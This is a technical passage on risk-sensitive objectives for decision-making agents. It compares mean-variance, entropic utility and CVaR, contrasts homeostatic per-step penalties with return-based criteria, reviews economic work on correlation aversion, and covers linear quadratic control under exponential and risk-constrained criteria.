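Then take the logarithm, using log(1 + z) ≈ z − z²/2 and dropping everything beyond β²:

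$$\log E\big[e^{-\beta G}\big] \approx -\beta E[G] + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\Big(E[G^2] - E[G]^2\Big)$$

The bracket is the variance. Multiplying by −1/β gives

$$\mathrm{Ent}_\beta(G) \approx E[G] - \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)$$

So β = 0.1 corresponds to w = 0.05, the settings used above. For the original coin flip between 0 and 25, the approximation quickly gets worse as β grows:

| β | Exact entropic value | Mean minus β/2 times variance |
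|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.72 | 11.72 |
| 0.1 | 6.14 | 4.69 |
| 0.2 | 3.43 | −3.13 |

The last approximation can't be right, since the coin flip never pays less than 0.

If G has a normal distribution, the approximation is exact for every β. Otherwise the next term is β²/6 times the third central moment, E[(G − E[G])³], which measures how lopsided the distribution is. Because the coefficient is positive, a long tail of good totals raises the entropic value and a long tail of bad ones lowers it. The mean-variance criterion doesn't include this term, so it doesn't distinguish between the two tails.

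A long bad tail can make the approximation far too optimistic. In another example from Liu and Koenig, an agent has to reach a goal, and each attempt succeeds half the time. One action gives a reward of −1 per attempt and the other gives −2, without discounting. With a β of about 0.69, each extra attempt at the first action halves the probability but doubles the weight in the average, so the sum diverges and the expected utility is minus infinity. The second action also gets minus infinity, so the criterion ranks the two equally, although the second loses twice as much on every path. The approximation gives −2.7 for the first action, which looks ordinary. Discounting bounded rewards removes the problem because it limits the total loss.

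Smith and Chapman derive the same approximation for non-negative costs, assuming that θ is small enough and that the moments E[Cⁿ] all stay below some fixed number. The second assumption means the cost can't exceed 1, because powers of any number above 1 grow without limit. Larger costs have to be scaled down first, and θ scaled up to match.

### A free lottery ticket

Suppose someone offers the agent a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning 100 and no chance of a loss. The table gives the scores for this ticket and for a 10% chance of losing 100, with the same settings as before.

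| Option | Mean | Mean-variance (w = 0.05) | Entropic value (β = 0.1) | CVaR at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% chance of +100 | 10 | −35 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 10% chance of −100 | −10 | −55 | −77 | −20 |

The mean-variance agent refuses the ticket, and would even pay to avoid it. The ticket adds 10 to the mean, but its variance of 900 lowers the score by 45. This violates monotonicity, the requirement that improving one of a gamble's outcomes never lowers its score. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats a well-known example with four equally likely payoffs, in which an investor with w = 1 prefers payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1, 2, 3 and 5.

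We can find out when this happens by improving one payoff x slightly. If x has probability p, the score changes at the rate

$$p\,\big[1 - 2w\,(x - E[G])\big]$$

which is negative once x is more than 1/(2w) above the mean. With w = 0.05 that limit is 10. The lottery prize is 90 above the mean, and even the coin flip is over the limit, since 25 is 12.5 above its mean. The agent would score a coin flip between 0 and 20 at 5.0, higher than the 4.7 it gives to the one between 0 and 25. So the opening example already has mean-variance penalising the agent for good luck, although its choice of the sure 10 looks sensible.

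Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz reach the same limit with a different approach. Their family of monotone criteria includes mean-variance, with w = ½, only when no payoff exceeds the mean by more than 1.

Using the standard deviation instead of the variance doesn't solve the problem. The ticket's standard deviation is 30, so an agent that subtracts more than a third of the standard deviation from the mean will still refuse the ticket. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, note that most practical measures of spread aren't monotone. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, finds the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation attractive as a criterion for costs, but objects that it isn't coherent. Coherence requires four conditions, including monotonicity. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional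 value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, note that CVaR is coherent.

Maccheroni and colleagues proposed one repair in 2009, which is to cap high payoffs before calculating the mean and variance. For the ticket, with w = 0.05, any prize above about 11.1 counts as 11.1, and the score is 0.56. The agent now takes the ticket, but it has no preference between a prize of 12 and one of a million. Wang and colleagues modify the repair so that increasing any payoff raises the score at or above some minimum rate.

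CVaR similarly leaves out gains that fall outside the worst outcomes. At 50%, the ticket scores 0, the same as having no ticket, because the worst half of the runs contains no winners. The agent is therefore indifferent to picking it up. It would also choose a sure 1 over an even chance of a million and otherwise nothing.

Only the entropic agent strictly prefers the ticket to nothing, though it doesn't value it much. With β = 0.1, a 10% chance of winning is never worth more than 1.054, however large the prize. Losses have no such limit, so a 10% chance of losing 100 is worth −77, and a 10% chance of losing 200 is worth −177. A designer who picks β by looking at moderate gambles could therefore get an agent whose choices depend almost entirely on avoiding one rare disaster.

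### The two criteria in simulated control systems

Smith and Chapman compared exponential utility and CVaR on two simulated systems in which the agent minimises a total cost. A thermostat tries to keep a room between 20 and 21°C for an hour, and the cost depends on how far the temperature is from that range. A pump moves rainwater between two tanks during a four-hour storm, and the cost is the volume that flows into sewers which can spill untreated wastewater into rivers. For each setting, they simulated 10 million runs. (Their θ is −2 times the θ defined in the first section, and the figures below use the first section's version.)

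The effect of raising θ depended on the starting state. With the room starting at 19.8 or 20°C, raising θ to values up to 30 lowered the variance of the cost and raised its mean, as it should if exponential utility worked like mean-variance. With the room starting at 20.5°C or warmer, this trade-off was tiny and ended at a θ of about 1.25 to 1.5. Beyond that, a more cautious setting increased both the mean and the variance. In the stormwater system, the effect also varied with the initial water levels, and from one starting point the mean and the variance both rose as θ increased.

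Raising θ can increase both the average cost and the variance, even in a single choice with no computational error. Suppose one option has a 1% chance of costing 20 and otherwise costs nothing, and another costs 0 or 5 with equal chances. At θ = 0.1, their certainty equivalents are 0.6 and 2.8, so the agent chooses the first option. At θ = 1, they are 15.4 and 4.3, so it chooses the second. Its average cost rises from 0.2 to 2.5 and the variance from 4.0 to 6.25. The agent switches to avoid the rare cost of 20, which dominates the exponential average but contributes much less to the variance. θ can be read as the weight on variance only within the range where the approximation holds, and Smith and Chapman stress that a designer doesn't know that range in advance.

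CVaR is easier to explain to someone who has to approve the system, because an α of 1% refers to the worst 1% of storms and the score is still a volume of water. In both simulated systems, lowering α gave a consistent trade-off between the value-at-risk and the average excess beyond it. Smith and Chapman therefore consider CVaR the better match for stormwater rules, which engineers often write in terms of ten-year or hundred-year storms. However, CVaR took far more computing time.

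Knowing what α means isn't enough to choose its value. In a one-step example, Smith and Chapman found that each α had a different best decision. A controller tuned to the worst 1% of storms may therefore do worse than necessary in the worst 10%.

They see exponential utility as more suitable for indoor heating, where comfort is subjective and an extreme temperature is an inconvenience. Its link to mean and variance is attractive there because people want a room that is close to the right temperature on average and doesn't vary much. But their own thermostat, which was a heating system, led them to doubt whether θ controls mean and variance satisfactorily in practice.

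## Does the agent dislike fluctuation or uncertainty?

An agent can dislike fluctuation without disliking uncertainty, or the reverse. Fluctuation is variation over time within one run, foreseeable or not, while uncertainty is variation between the runs that are possible at the start. For example, if an employer pays a whole year's salary every December, the employee's income fluctuates a great deal over the year, but none of it is uncertain.

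Consider four payment plans that cover two days and have an average total of 10:

- The steady plan pays 5 on both days.
- The late plan pays nothing on the first day and 10 on the second.
- The offsetting plan pays 10 on one day and nothing on the other, and a coin flip decides which day.
- The all-or-nothing plan pays either 10 on both days or nothing on both, again by a coin flip.

The table scores them without discounting. The per-step penalty is the squared distance of each payment from 5.

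| Plan | Summed squared distance from 5 | Variance of the return | CVaR at 50% | Entropic value (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Late | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Offsetting | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| All-or-nothing | 50 | 100 | 0 | 5.7 |

Under the return criteria, only the all-or-nothing plan ranks below the steady one, because only its total is uncertain. An agent that uses one of these criteria does not mind waiting for its money, or a coin flip that changes the date of a payment but not the amount. The per-step penalty ranks the steady plan first and the other three equally below it, so the agent dislikes the late plan, which involves no chance, as much as an all-or-nothing coin flip.

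We can see why by splitting the expected penalty for a single payment x into two parts:

$$E\big[(x-5)^2\big] = \big(E[x]-5\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

The first part is the foreseeable deviation and the second is the deviation due to chance. Each day contributes 25 to the first part in the late plan, 25 to the second part in the two coin-flip plans, and nothing to the other part. Both parts count equally because a per-step penalty applies to any distance from the set point, whatever the cause, so it penalises uncertainty as well as fluctuation.

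### Why correlation drops out of a per-step penalty

The offsetting and all-or-nothing plans differ only in how the two payments go together. On each day, taken separately, both plans pay 0 or 10 with equal chances. For any penalty D,

$$E\big[D(x_1)+D(x_2)\big] = E[D(x_1)] + E[D(x_2)]$$

and each term on the right depends only on that day's own distribution. Changing the shape of D therefore can't help. A steeper drive makes the agent more averse to a bad day, but it still doesn't matter to the agent whether bad days come together.

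The variance of the return has an extra term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_1+x_2) = \mathrm{Var}(x_1)+\mathrm{Var}(x_2)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)$$

The first two terms are 25 each in both plans. The covariance is −25 when the payments offset each other and +25 when they come together, so the variance of the total is 0 in the first case and 100 in the second. If the agent flips a fresh coin each day, the covariance is zero and the variance is 50.

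### When the penalised variable is a stock

So far the penalty has applied to the payments, which are a flow. But most internal states in homeostatic models are stocks, such as stored energy or battery charge, and a stock carries over from one day to the next. Suppose the agent's stock starts at its set point, loses 5 a day through use, and gains each day's payment. The penalty is now the squared distance of the stock from its set point at the end of each day.

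| Plan | Penalty on day one | Penalty on day two | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Offsetting | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| All-or-nothing | 25 | 100 | 125 |

The all-or-nothing plan is now by far the worst. Whichever way the coin lands, the stock is 5 away from its set point after the first day and 10 away after the second. In the offsetting plan, the second payment brings the stock back to its set point.

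The column for day two matches the variance of the return in the earlier table. The stock at the end of a run is total payments minus the total used, and here average total payments equal the amount used, so the expected squared deviation on the last day is exactly Var(G). The column for day one adds a penalty for being away from the set point before the last day. A homeostatic agent with a stock therefore dislikes both the fluctuation in the late plan and the uncertainty in the all-or-nothing plan.

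How much correlation matters depends on how well the stock retains past deviations. Suppose only a fraction κ of a deviation survives until the next day, as when a room loses heat. The summed penalty is then 25 + 25(1 − κ)² for the offsetting plan and 25 + 25(1 + κ)² for the all-or-nothing plan, a difference of 100κ. With κ = 0, the stock behaves like a flow and the two penalties are equal. With κ = 0.5, they are 31.25 and 81.25. So two agents with the same drive function can differ in their attitude to long runs of bad luck because one retains less of each deviation.

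Even with a perfect stock, the agent's objective depends on how payments are correlated with one another, but not on how the stock's deviations are. Suppose a robot is penalized 25 for each day its battery is 5 below the set point. In half of its runs the battery stays at that level for all ten days, and in the rest it stays exactly at the set point. A second robot, penalized the same way, has a battery that alternates daily between the two levels in every run. Both robots have an expected penalty of 125, but the first robot's penalty is either 0 or 250 depending on the run, while the second's is always 125. A designer who cared about this difference would have to apply a risk measure to the summed penalty.

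### Not knowing a fact that stays the same

The all-or-nothing plan represents a common situation, in which the agent does not know a fact that holds for the whole run. A forager may not know whether a new feeding ground is rich or poor. A controller may rely on a sensor with an unknown calibration error, and an investor may have the wrong estimate of an asset's average yield. In each case the same error recurs at every step.

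A forager can spend ten days at either of two feeding grounds. The first supplies 0 or 10 units of food each day, decided by a fresh coin flip. The second supplies the same amount every day, either 0 or 10 with equal probability, but the forager doesn't know which. The average total is 50 units at both.

| | Fresh flips | One unknown fact |
|---|---|---|
| Summed penalty on the flow | 250 | 250 |
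| Summed penalty on the stock | 1,375 | 9,625 |
| Variance of the return | 250 | 2,500 |
| Entropic value (β = 0.1) | 38.0 | 6.9 |
| CVaR at 50% | 37.7 | 0 |

With fresh flips, good and bad days partly cancel, so the variance of the total grows in proportion to the number of days, T. With one unknown fact, nothing cancels and the variance grows with T², so it is T times as large as with fresh flips. For a penalty on a stock, the corresponding factor is (2T + 1)/3, which is 7 for ten days, and for a penalty on a flow it is always 1. Increasing the weight on a flow penalty therefore can't make an agent more careful about the unknown fact than about fresh flips, because it raises the penalty equally in both cases.

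All of this assumes that the forager stays for ten days whatever happens. But the forager can discover a lasting fact and may be able to act on it. If it can leave after an empty first day for a ground that reliably supplies 5 a day, its total from trying the unknown ground is 45 or 100. The CVaR rises from 0 to 45 and the entropic value from 6.9 to 51.9, so the entropic agent now prefers the unknown ground to a certain 50. Return criteria penalize uncertainty about a lasting fact most when the agent can't discover the fact in time, or can't change course when it does.

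### Three classes of objective

The examples fall into three classes by what information about a policy the objective uses. Occupancy, the share of time a policy is expected to spend in each state and action, is again useful here.

| Class | What determines the score | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear in occupancy | A weighted average over the places the policy visits | Expected return, expected per-step penalty |
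| Curved in occupancy | A nonlinear function of those expected shares | Reward volatility, evenness of visits, distance from an expert's visits |
| Dependent on single runs | The distribution of what happens within each run | Return variance, entropic value, CVaR |

Curved functions of occupancy can express goals that no per-step reward can, such as visiting all states equally often, but they can't express caution about totals. On average, the late, offsetting and all-or-nothing plans each pay 0 half of the time and 10 the other half. Their occupancy over payments is therefore the same, and any function of it, however curved, gives all three plans the same value.

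*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws a related distinction between functions applied before and after averaging over runs. If the function is the square root and we apply it after averaging, the all-or-nothing plan's average total of 10 becomes 3.16, the same as for the late plan. If we take the root of each run's total first, the all-or-nothing plan scores only 2.24, the average of 0 and √20. Applying an increasing function after averaging a single return never changes which policy is best, so to make the agent averse to an uncertain total, we have to apply the function before averaging.

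The classification also depends on what the designer includes in the state. Adding the stock gives the offsetting and all-or-nothing plans different occupancies, so a per-step penalty can separate them. Adding the total reward collected so far captures all the history that a return criterion needs in problems of fixed length with deterministic rewards. For these problems, *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) proves that a policy using only the current state, the time and the total so far can reproduce the return distribution of any policy that uses the full history.

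### One run or many

Another weakness of objectives that are curved in occupancy is that the expected shares of time may not match any actual run. Suppose an agent is meant to divide its time equally between two sites, but it flips a coin at the start and stays at one site for the whole run. Its expected occupancy is half and half, so it gets the top score, even though it never divides its time within a run.

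Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) analyse this problem in general in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*. If d is the share of time one run spends in each state, and F is the function that scores those shares, the usual objective is F(E[d]), the score of the average d over infinitely many runs. Someone who deploys a trading strategy only once cares instead about E[F(d)], the average score of a single run. The two are equal if F is linear, so the issue doesn't arise for an ordinary reward or a per-step penalty. If F is curved, they can differ, by Jensen's inequality.

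In one test, an agent with six steps has to spread its time evenly over three states. The policy that is best for single runs achieves a perfectly even spread every time, but it has to remember where it has been. The policy that is best for the expected occupancy chooses at random in all three states, and some of its runs are uneven.

Mutti and colleagues report a similar advantage in a small investment problem with safe and risky assets, which they score by CVaR at 40%. This result is harder to interpret than the exploration test because they write the objective as the CVaR of one run's average reward. CVaR requires a distribution over runs, and a single run with fixed rewards has only one average.

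They also bound the loss from optimising the wrong objective. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

$$4LT\sqrt{\frac{2S\log(4T/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of runs over which the shares are averaged, T their length, S the number of states, and L a limit on how steeply F can change. Halving this bound takes four times as many runs. Since it is an upper bound, it doesn't show that the loss is large in any particular problem, and the evidence for that comes from the tests.

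*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues that the difference also matters for runs that never end, where Mutti and colleagues had expected it to fade. With discounting, it matters because the early steps carry most of the weight, so the discounted shares of a single run remain random however long it lasts.

The number of runs matters for return criteria as well. If a company operates 100 robots and each has its own all-or-nothing coin flip, the average total per robot has a variance of 1 instead of 100. If a single flip decides the outcome for all of them, perhaps because they share a faulty sensor, the variance stays at 100. Ignorance can persist across runs as well as across steps, and when it does, adding robots does not reduce the variance.

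### Smoothing and risk aversion in economics

Economists have studied the same distinction since the 1970s, mostly with people's consumption at different dates in place of an agent's rewards. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a kind of risk aversion that exists only when a utility function has more than one argument. Applied to two dates, it is now called correlation aversion, and it means preferring the offsetting plan to the all-or-nothing plan. For a utility function U of the two payments, the advantage of the offsetting plan is

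$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[U(0,10)+U(10,0)-U(0,0)-U(10,10)\big]$$

If U is a sum of one function per date, everything in the bracket cancels. Richard showed that additive utility never has this kind of risk aversion. His result is the economists' counterpart of the result above for per-step penalties. The bracket is positive only if an extra unit on one date is worth less when the other date goes well. The exponential utility of a total has this property.

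A model that Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2016), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, use has a curve in both places:

$$E\Big[\varphi\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t u(x_t)\Big)\Big]$$

The inner curve u makes the agent want similar amounts on every date, and the outer curve φ makes it want a predictable total of u. The battery agent has only the inner curve, and an income agent with a utility function has only the outer one. If both curves are square roots and there is no discounting, the steady plan scores 2.11, the late and offsetting plans each score 1.78, and the all-or-nothing plan scores 1.26. This agent dislikes uneven amounts, but it dislikes an uncertain total more.

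The standard model in economics leaves out φ, so u determines both the agent's aversion to risk and its desire to smooth consumption over time. Making u more concave increases both. *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level* says this restriction has neither theoretical justification nor empirical support. Economists measure smoothing by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is high when people readily shift consumption to whichever date offers better terms. With a power function for u, relative risk aversion (the bend −u″/u′ times the amount) is the reciprocal of this elasticity. The model therefore implies that anyone who strongly dislikes an uneven income also strongly dislikes gambles.

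Bommier (2007), in *Risk Aversion, Intertemporal Elasticity of Substitution and Correlation Aversion*, showed what it takes to separate the two. If the payment is x on both dates and there is no discounting, the result reduces to

$$\text{relative risk aversion} - \frac{1}{\text{elasticity}} = x \cdot \text{coefficient of correlation aversion}$$

In this model, an agent can therefore be more averse to risk than to fluctuation only if it is correlation averse.

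Another way to separate them is to apply the outer curve afresh at every step. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, developed a theory of people who care about when uncertainty resolves, and Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, built on such recursive preferences to separate risk attitudes from the willingness to substitute over time. A common form is

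$$V_t = u(c_t) + \gamma\,\varphi^{-1}\big(E[\varphi(V_{t+1})]\big)$$

where c_t is consumption at time t. The second term is the discounted certainty equivalent of everything that follows.

A drawback of this separation is that these agents may give up some reward to learn their outcome early, even if they can do nothing with the information. A criterion that depends only on the distribution of G can't produce this preference, since the timing of the information doesn't affect the total. In *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, Kubler, Selden and Wei (2019) state that no existing dynamic model combines time consistency, indifference to when risk resolves, and separate attitudes to time and risk. They then look for the special conditions under which one model has all three in a savings and investment problem.

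The liking for early news complicates correlation aversion. Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares a single coin flip that settles all future consumption with a fresh flip every period. Fresh flips let good and bad periods offset each other, but with the single flip the person learns everything at once. Stanca proves that a person whose curve φ favours early news at every discount factor is correlation averse exactly when φ is concave and its relative risk aversion never falls as its argument rises. Epstein and Zin's form meets this condition.

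Stanca also proposes a measure called the persistence premium, the share of consumption a person would give up to remove all persistence from it. For our plans, an entropic agent with β = 0.1 would accept a cut of about 32% in every payment to replace the all-or-nothing flip with two fresh ones. The premium can be used to check whether a chosen level of risk aversion is plausible, and Stanca finds that settings common in macroeconomics and finance imply unreasonably high premiums. Under a slightly stronger condition on φ, the same preferences are equivalent to planning for the worst of several probability models, with a larger penalty on models further from the person's own. This is some evidence that aversion to persistent risk is closely related to worry about being wrong from the start.

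### Do people dislike correlation?

Andersen and colleagues tested this in 2009 with a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. Each made 40 choices between two options that paid on two dates. One option paid a large and a small amount, with chance deciding which came first. The other paid either two large amounts or two small ones. In one version the amounts were 3,850 and 100 kroner. These choices also depend on u and on discounting. To estimate all the parameters together, the researchers also had participants choose between lotteries for the same day and between sure amounts on different days.

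They modelled u as the power function x^(1−r)/(1−r) and φ as the same function with η in place of r, so a curve is a straight line when its parameter is zero. The estimates were 0.35 for r and 0.32 for η, which implies a relative risk aversion of about 0.45. When they fixed η at zero, the estimate of r rose to 0.55, because u then had to account for choices that came from the curvature of φ. For an even chance of two large or two small payments, with an expected total of 3,950 kroner, the estimated risk premium was 1,522 kroner, compared with 910 kroner without correlation aversion.

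These figures depend on the chosen functions. Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, avoided this by asking 256 students how much money today they would accept in place of lotteries that paid €5 or €10 on each of two dates. In the first version, both dates paid the same amount. In the second, one date paid €5 and the other €10. In the third, the two draws were independent. The students valued the second version above the first by 5.6% to 8.0% of the value of the third, depending on the dates.

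An entropic agent with β = 0.1 per euro and no discounting would show a gap of 8.4%, while an agent that maximised CVaR at 50% would show a gap of 40%. The average student therefore looks like a mildly cautious entropic agent, but only at these stakes. With the same β, the entropic agent would value a 50% chance of winning a million euros at less than €7.

Individual students also differed widely from the averages. When Rohde and Yu classified each student by the majority of their answers, 34–38% were neutral to correlation and 12–17% preferred it. An additive model may therefore describe a sizeable minority quite well. Describing each date's lottery separately, which encourages students to overlook correlation, made no detectable difference.

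A majority of students also had different attitudes to positive and negative correlation. Rohde and Yu conclude that these students violate every model that takes an expected utility over whole payment sequences, including the model with two curves. Measurement error may explain some of the difference. Both attitudes are calculated from the value a student gave to the independent version, so a student who happens to overstate that value will appear more averse to positive correlation and less attracted to negative correlation. The two measures were negatively related across students, which is what such errors would produce.

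Lanier, Miao and colleagues (2024) also found strong evidence of correlation aversion, using a method that tests whether choices are consistent with broad families of utility functions. The cause is less clear. Wang (2026), in *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting*, derives correlation aversion without applying a curved function to the total. In that model, it results from how people divide limited attention among the payments in a sequence when shifting attention takes effort.

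Using money also creates a problem. Someone who can save and borrow freely can spread each payment over time, so the total determines what they can consume. They would prefer the offsetting plan because its total is certain, even if their utility for consumption were additive. Andersen and colleagues assume that their participants had no access to perfect capital markets. To the extent that people do save and borrow, these experiments measure aversion to an uncertain total, and give weaker evidence about whether people mind good periods of consumption coming with other good periods, and bad with bad.

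## When does random noise change what the agent does?

So far we have used the objectives only to score fixed plans. An agent that is still acting can also respond to uncertainty, for instance by correcting its deviations more strongly when there is more noise. Engineers can work out exactly when this happens, because control theory includes a model of regulation that they can solve by hand.

### The linear quadratic regulator

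The model is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). "Linear" means the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the agent's action, plus random noise. "Quadratic" means the penalty at each step is the squared deviation from a target plus the squared effort. A homeostatic agent fits this model if its body responds linearly and its penalty is the squared drive plus the squared effort.

Take a single step with all weights equal to 1. The agent is x away from its set point and shifts its state by u, and then noise w arrives with mean zero and variance s. The expected cost is

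$$E\big[(x+u+w)^2 + u^2\big] = (x+u)^2 + u^2 + s$$

because the cross term 2(x+u)w averages to zero. The best choice is u = −x/2. The agent corrects half of its deviation whether s is 0 or 100, and the noise only adds s to the bill.

Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, explain why this carries over to longer runs. If the total penalty after the next step is a quadratic function of the state, noise adds a constant to its average and does not change the best action. That action is linear in the state, so the total penalty from the present step onwards is also quadratic, and the same argument applies to the step before. In a long run with unit weights, the agent corrects about 62% of its deviation at each step, because any deviation it leaves will be penalised again later. This percentage is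 the same at every noise level.

Control theorists use "certainty equivalence" to mean that the best controller is the same with and without random noise. This is different from the certainty equivalent of a gamble. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) uses "certainty equivalence" in another sense, to mean estimating a model and then treating the estimate as exact.

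### The same cost inside an exponential

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, kept the linear system and the quadratic cost but minimised the expected exponential of the total. The best controller is still linear, but it now depends on the variance of the noise. For the single step with normally distributed noise,

$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log E\Big[e^{\theta\left((x+u+w)^2+u^2\right)}\Big] = u^2 + \frac{(x+u)^2}{1-2\theta s} + \text{a constant}$$

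The weight on the remaining deviation rises from 1 to 1/(1 − 2θs), so the agent corrects a fraction 1/(2 − 2θs) of its deviation.

| θs | Weight on deviation | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.25 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.5 | no finite solution | – |

The agent can't prevent the noise, but it works harder against it because the noise's effect on the cost depends on where the agent is. Suppose the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. At the set point, the squared deviation becomes 1 either way. At a deviation of 3, it becomes 4 or 16. The ordinary regulator minimizes only the average cost, and the noise adds 1 to that average in both places, so the noise doesn't change what the regulator does. The exponential criterion also penalizes the spread between 4 and 16, which the agent can shrink by moving closer to its set point.

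The last row of the table is a real limit. The normal density falls off like exp(−w²/2s) while the exponential of the cost grows like exp(θw²). Once θs reaches 0.5 the growth is at least as fast as the fall, the average is infinite for every action, and the criterion can no longer rank them. *Risk-sensitive control for a class of diffusions with jumps* (2019) calls this "breakdown" and stresses the need to find the range of θ that avoids it. The formula for the share corrected gives no warning, since it stays finite until θs = 1. *Risk Sensitive Utility*, a set of lecture notes, works through the same example and places the critical value where the formula itself blows up, which is twice too high here. (Some papers put a factor of ½ in front of the cost, as Roulet, Fazel and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm*, do. The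 one-step limit then reads θs = 1.)

For longer runs, Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, sets out the general recursion. Dynamic programming works backwards with a weight P on the squared deviation, which stands for all the costs still to come. With one variable, each step first replaces P by

$$\tilde P = \frac{P}{1 - 2\theta s P}$$

and then proceeds as for the ordinary regulator. At θ = 0 the replacement does nothing and s disappears from the calculation. At the last step P = 1, which gives the weights in the table.

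The recursion only works if 2θsP stays below 1 at every step. P grows as the calculation moves back from the end, so longer runs break down at smaller values of θs. With unit weights, θs has to stay below 0.5 for one step, about 0.29 for two and 0.26 for three, and the limit approaches 0.25 as the run gets longer. A value of θs that produces a moderate two-thirds correction in a single step is therefore on the edge of breakdown in a long run. Because only the product θs matters, a value of θ tuned under low noise can leave the problem without a solution when the noise variance doubles.

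Jang also found an exception, in which added noise does not change the risk-sensitive controller's correction. Engineers sometimes add random noise to a controller's own commands, for example as a hidden signature that exposes an attacker who replays old sensor readings. The correction stays the same provided that the cost counts the effort actually applied, including the noise. In the single step, the cost is then a parabola in the applied effort. The noise spreads that effort evenly around the agent's command, so the agent's best command is still the effort at the bottom of the parabola.

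Jacobson and Jang both conclude that certainty equivalence fails under the exponential criterion, while Whittle (1981), in *Risk-sensitive linear/quadratic/gaussian control*, shows that a modified version holds. These results are compatible because, in the modified version, the agent solves a problem without noise but uses pessimistic forecasts, and how pessimistic they are depends on the noise.

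QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* applies this to saving. A consumer with a squared penalty around a target level of consumption doesn't save more when income becomes riskier. A consumer who reapplies the exponential curve each period does save more, as a precaution. In a version fitted to post-war US data, saving changes as it would if the discount factor rose from 0.9971 to 0.9995, so we can't distinguish a cautious consumer from a patient one using data on saving alone.

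### Noise the agent can avoid

Noise can still change what an agent with a squared penalty does. The agent with the squared drive turned down the coin toss for food, where its choice determined how much noise it would face.

Suppose the one-step agent can choose between a quiet food source with variance 1 and a noisy one with variance 4. The expected penalty is 3 lower at the quiet source, so the agent will accept a fixed extra penalty of up to 3 to use it, however hungry it is. It corrects half of its deviation whichever source it chooses. An exponential agent with θ = 0.1 would accept up to 6.9 if it is at its set point, and up to 9.4 if it is 3 units away. It would then correct 56% of its deviation at the quiet source and 83% at the noisy one.

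Often the agent affects the noise less directly, because the noise grows with the action or with the state. Suppose the agent's push of u arrives as u(1 + v), where v is random with mean zero and variance q. The expected penalty gains a term qu², which acts as an extra penalty on effort, and the best correction falls from 1/2 of the deviation to 1/(2 + q). If the noise grows with the deviation instead, the agent has a reason to get close to its set point early. With two steps to go, its first correction is 60% of the deviation without such noise and 71% when q = 1. The same squared penalty can therefore make an agent correct less or more, depending on whether the noise grows with the action or with the state.

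*Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) uses noise of this kind to represent uncertainty about the model itself, and notes that the best controller then depends explicitly on that uncertainty. *Anomaly Detection Under Multiplicative Noise Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes that it is easy to find systems that the ordinary controller, which ignores this uncertainty, makes unstable in mean square, meaning that the average squared deviation grows without limit. The long-run regulator with unit weights is one such system. If q = 2.5 and the agent keeps correcting 62% per step, its average squared deviation grows by 10% a step. The best controller for that noise corrects only 27% per step, and the average squared deviation shrinks by 28% a step.

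### Limiting the variability of each step's cost

With a squared cost, the problem of infinite scores gets worse when the noise has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The exponential average can then be infinite for every positive θ, so the safety criterion can't be used in the cases where extreme events matter most.

*Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues, 2021) offers an alternative that only needs the noise to have a finite fourth moment. The method minimises the ordinary expected cost, subject to a limit on how unpredictable the state penalty is from one step to the next. The limit applies to the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared difference between the actual penalty and its forecast one step earlier.

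If y is the deviation the agent aims for and w is symmetric noise with variance s, the penalty is (y + w)² and its variance is 4sy² plus a constant. Tightening the limit on this variance therefore acts like an extra squared penalty on y. If μ is the limit's Lagrange multiplier, the weight on y² becomes 1 + 4μs. At μs = 0.25 the weight is 2 and the agent corrects two thirds, as the exponential agent does at θs = 0.25. But this weight is finite for every μ, so there is no breakdown.

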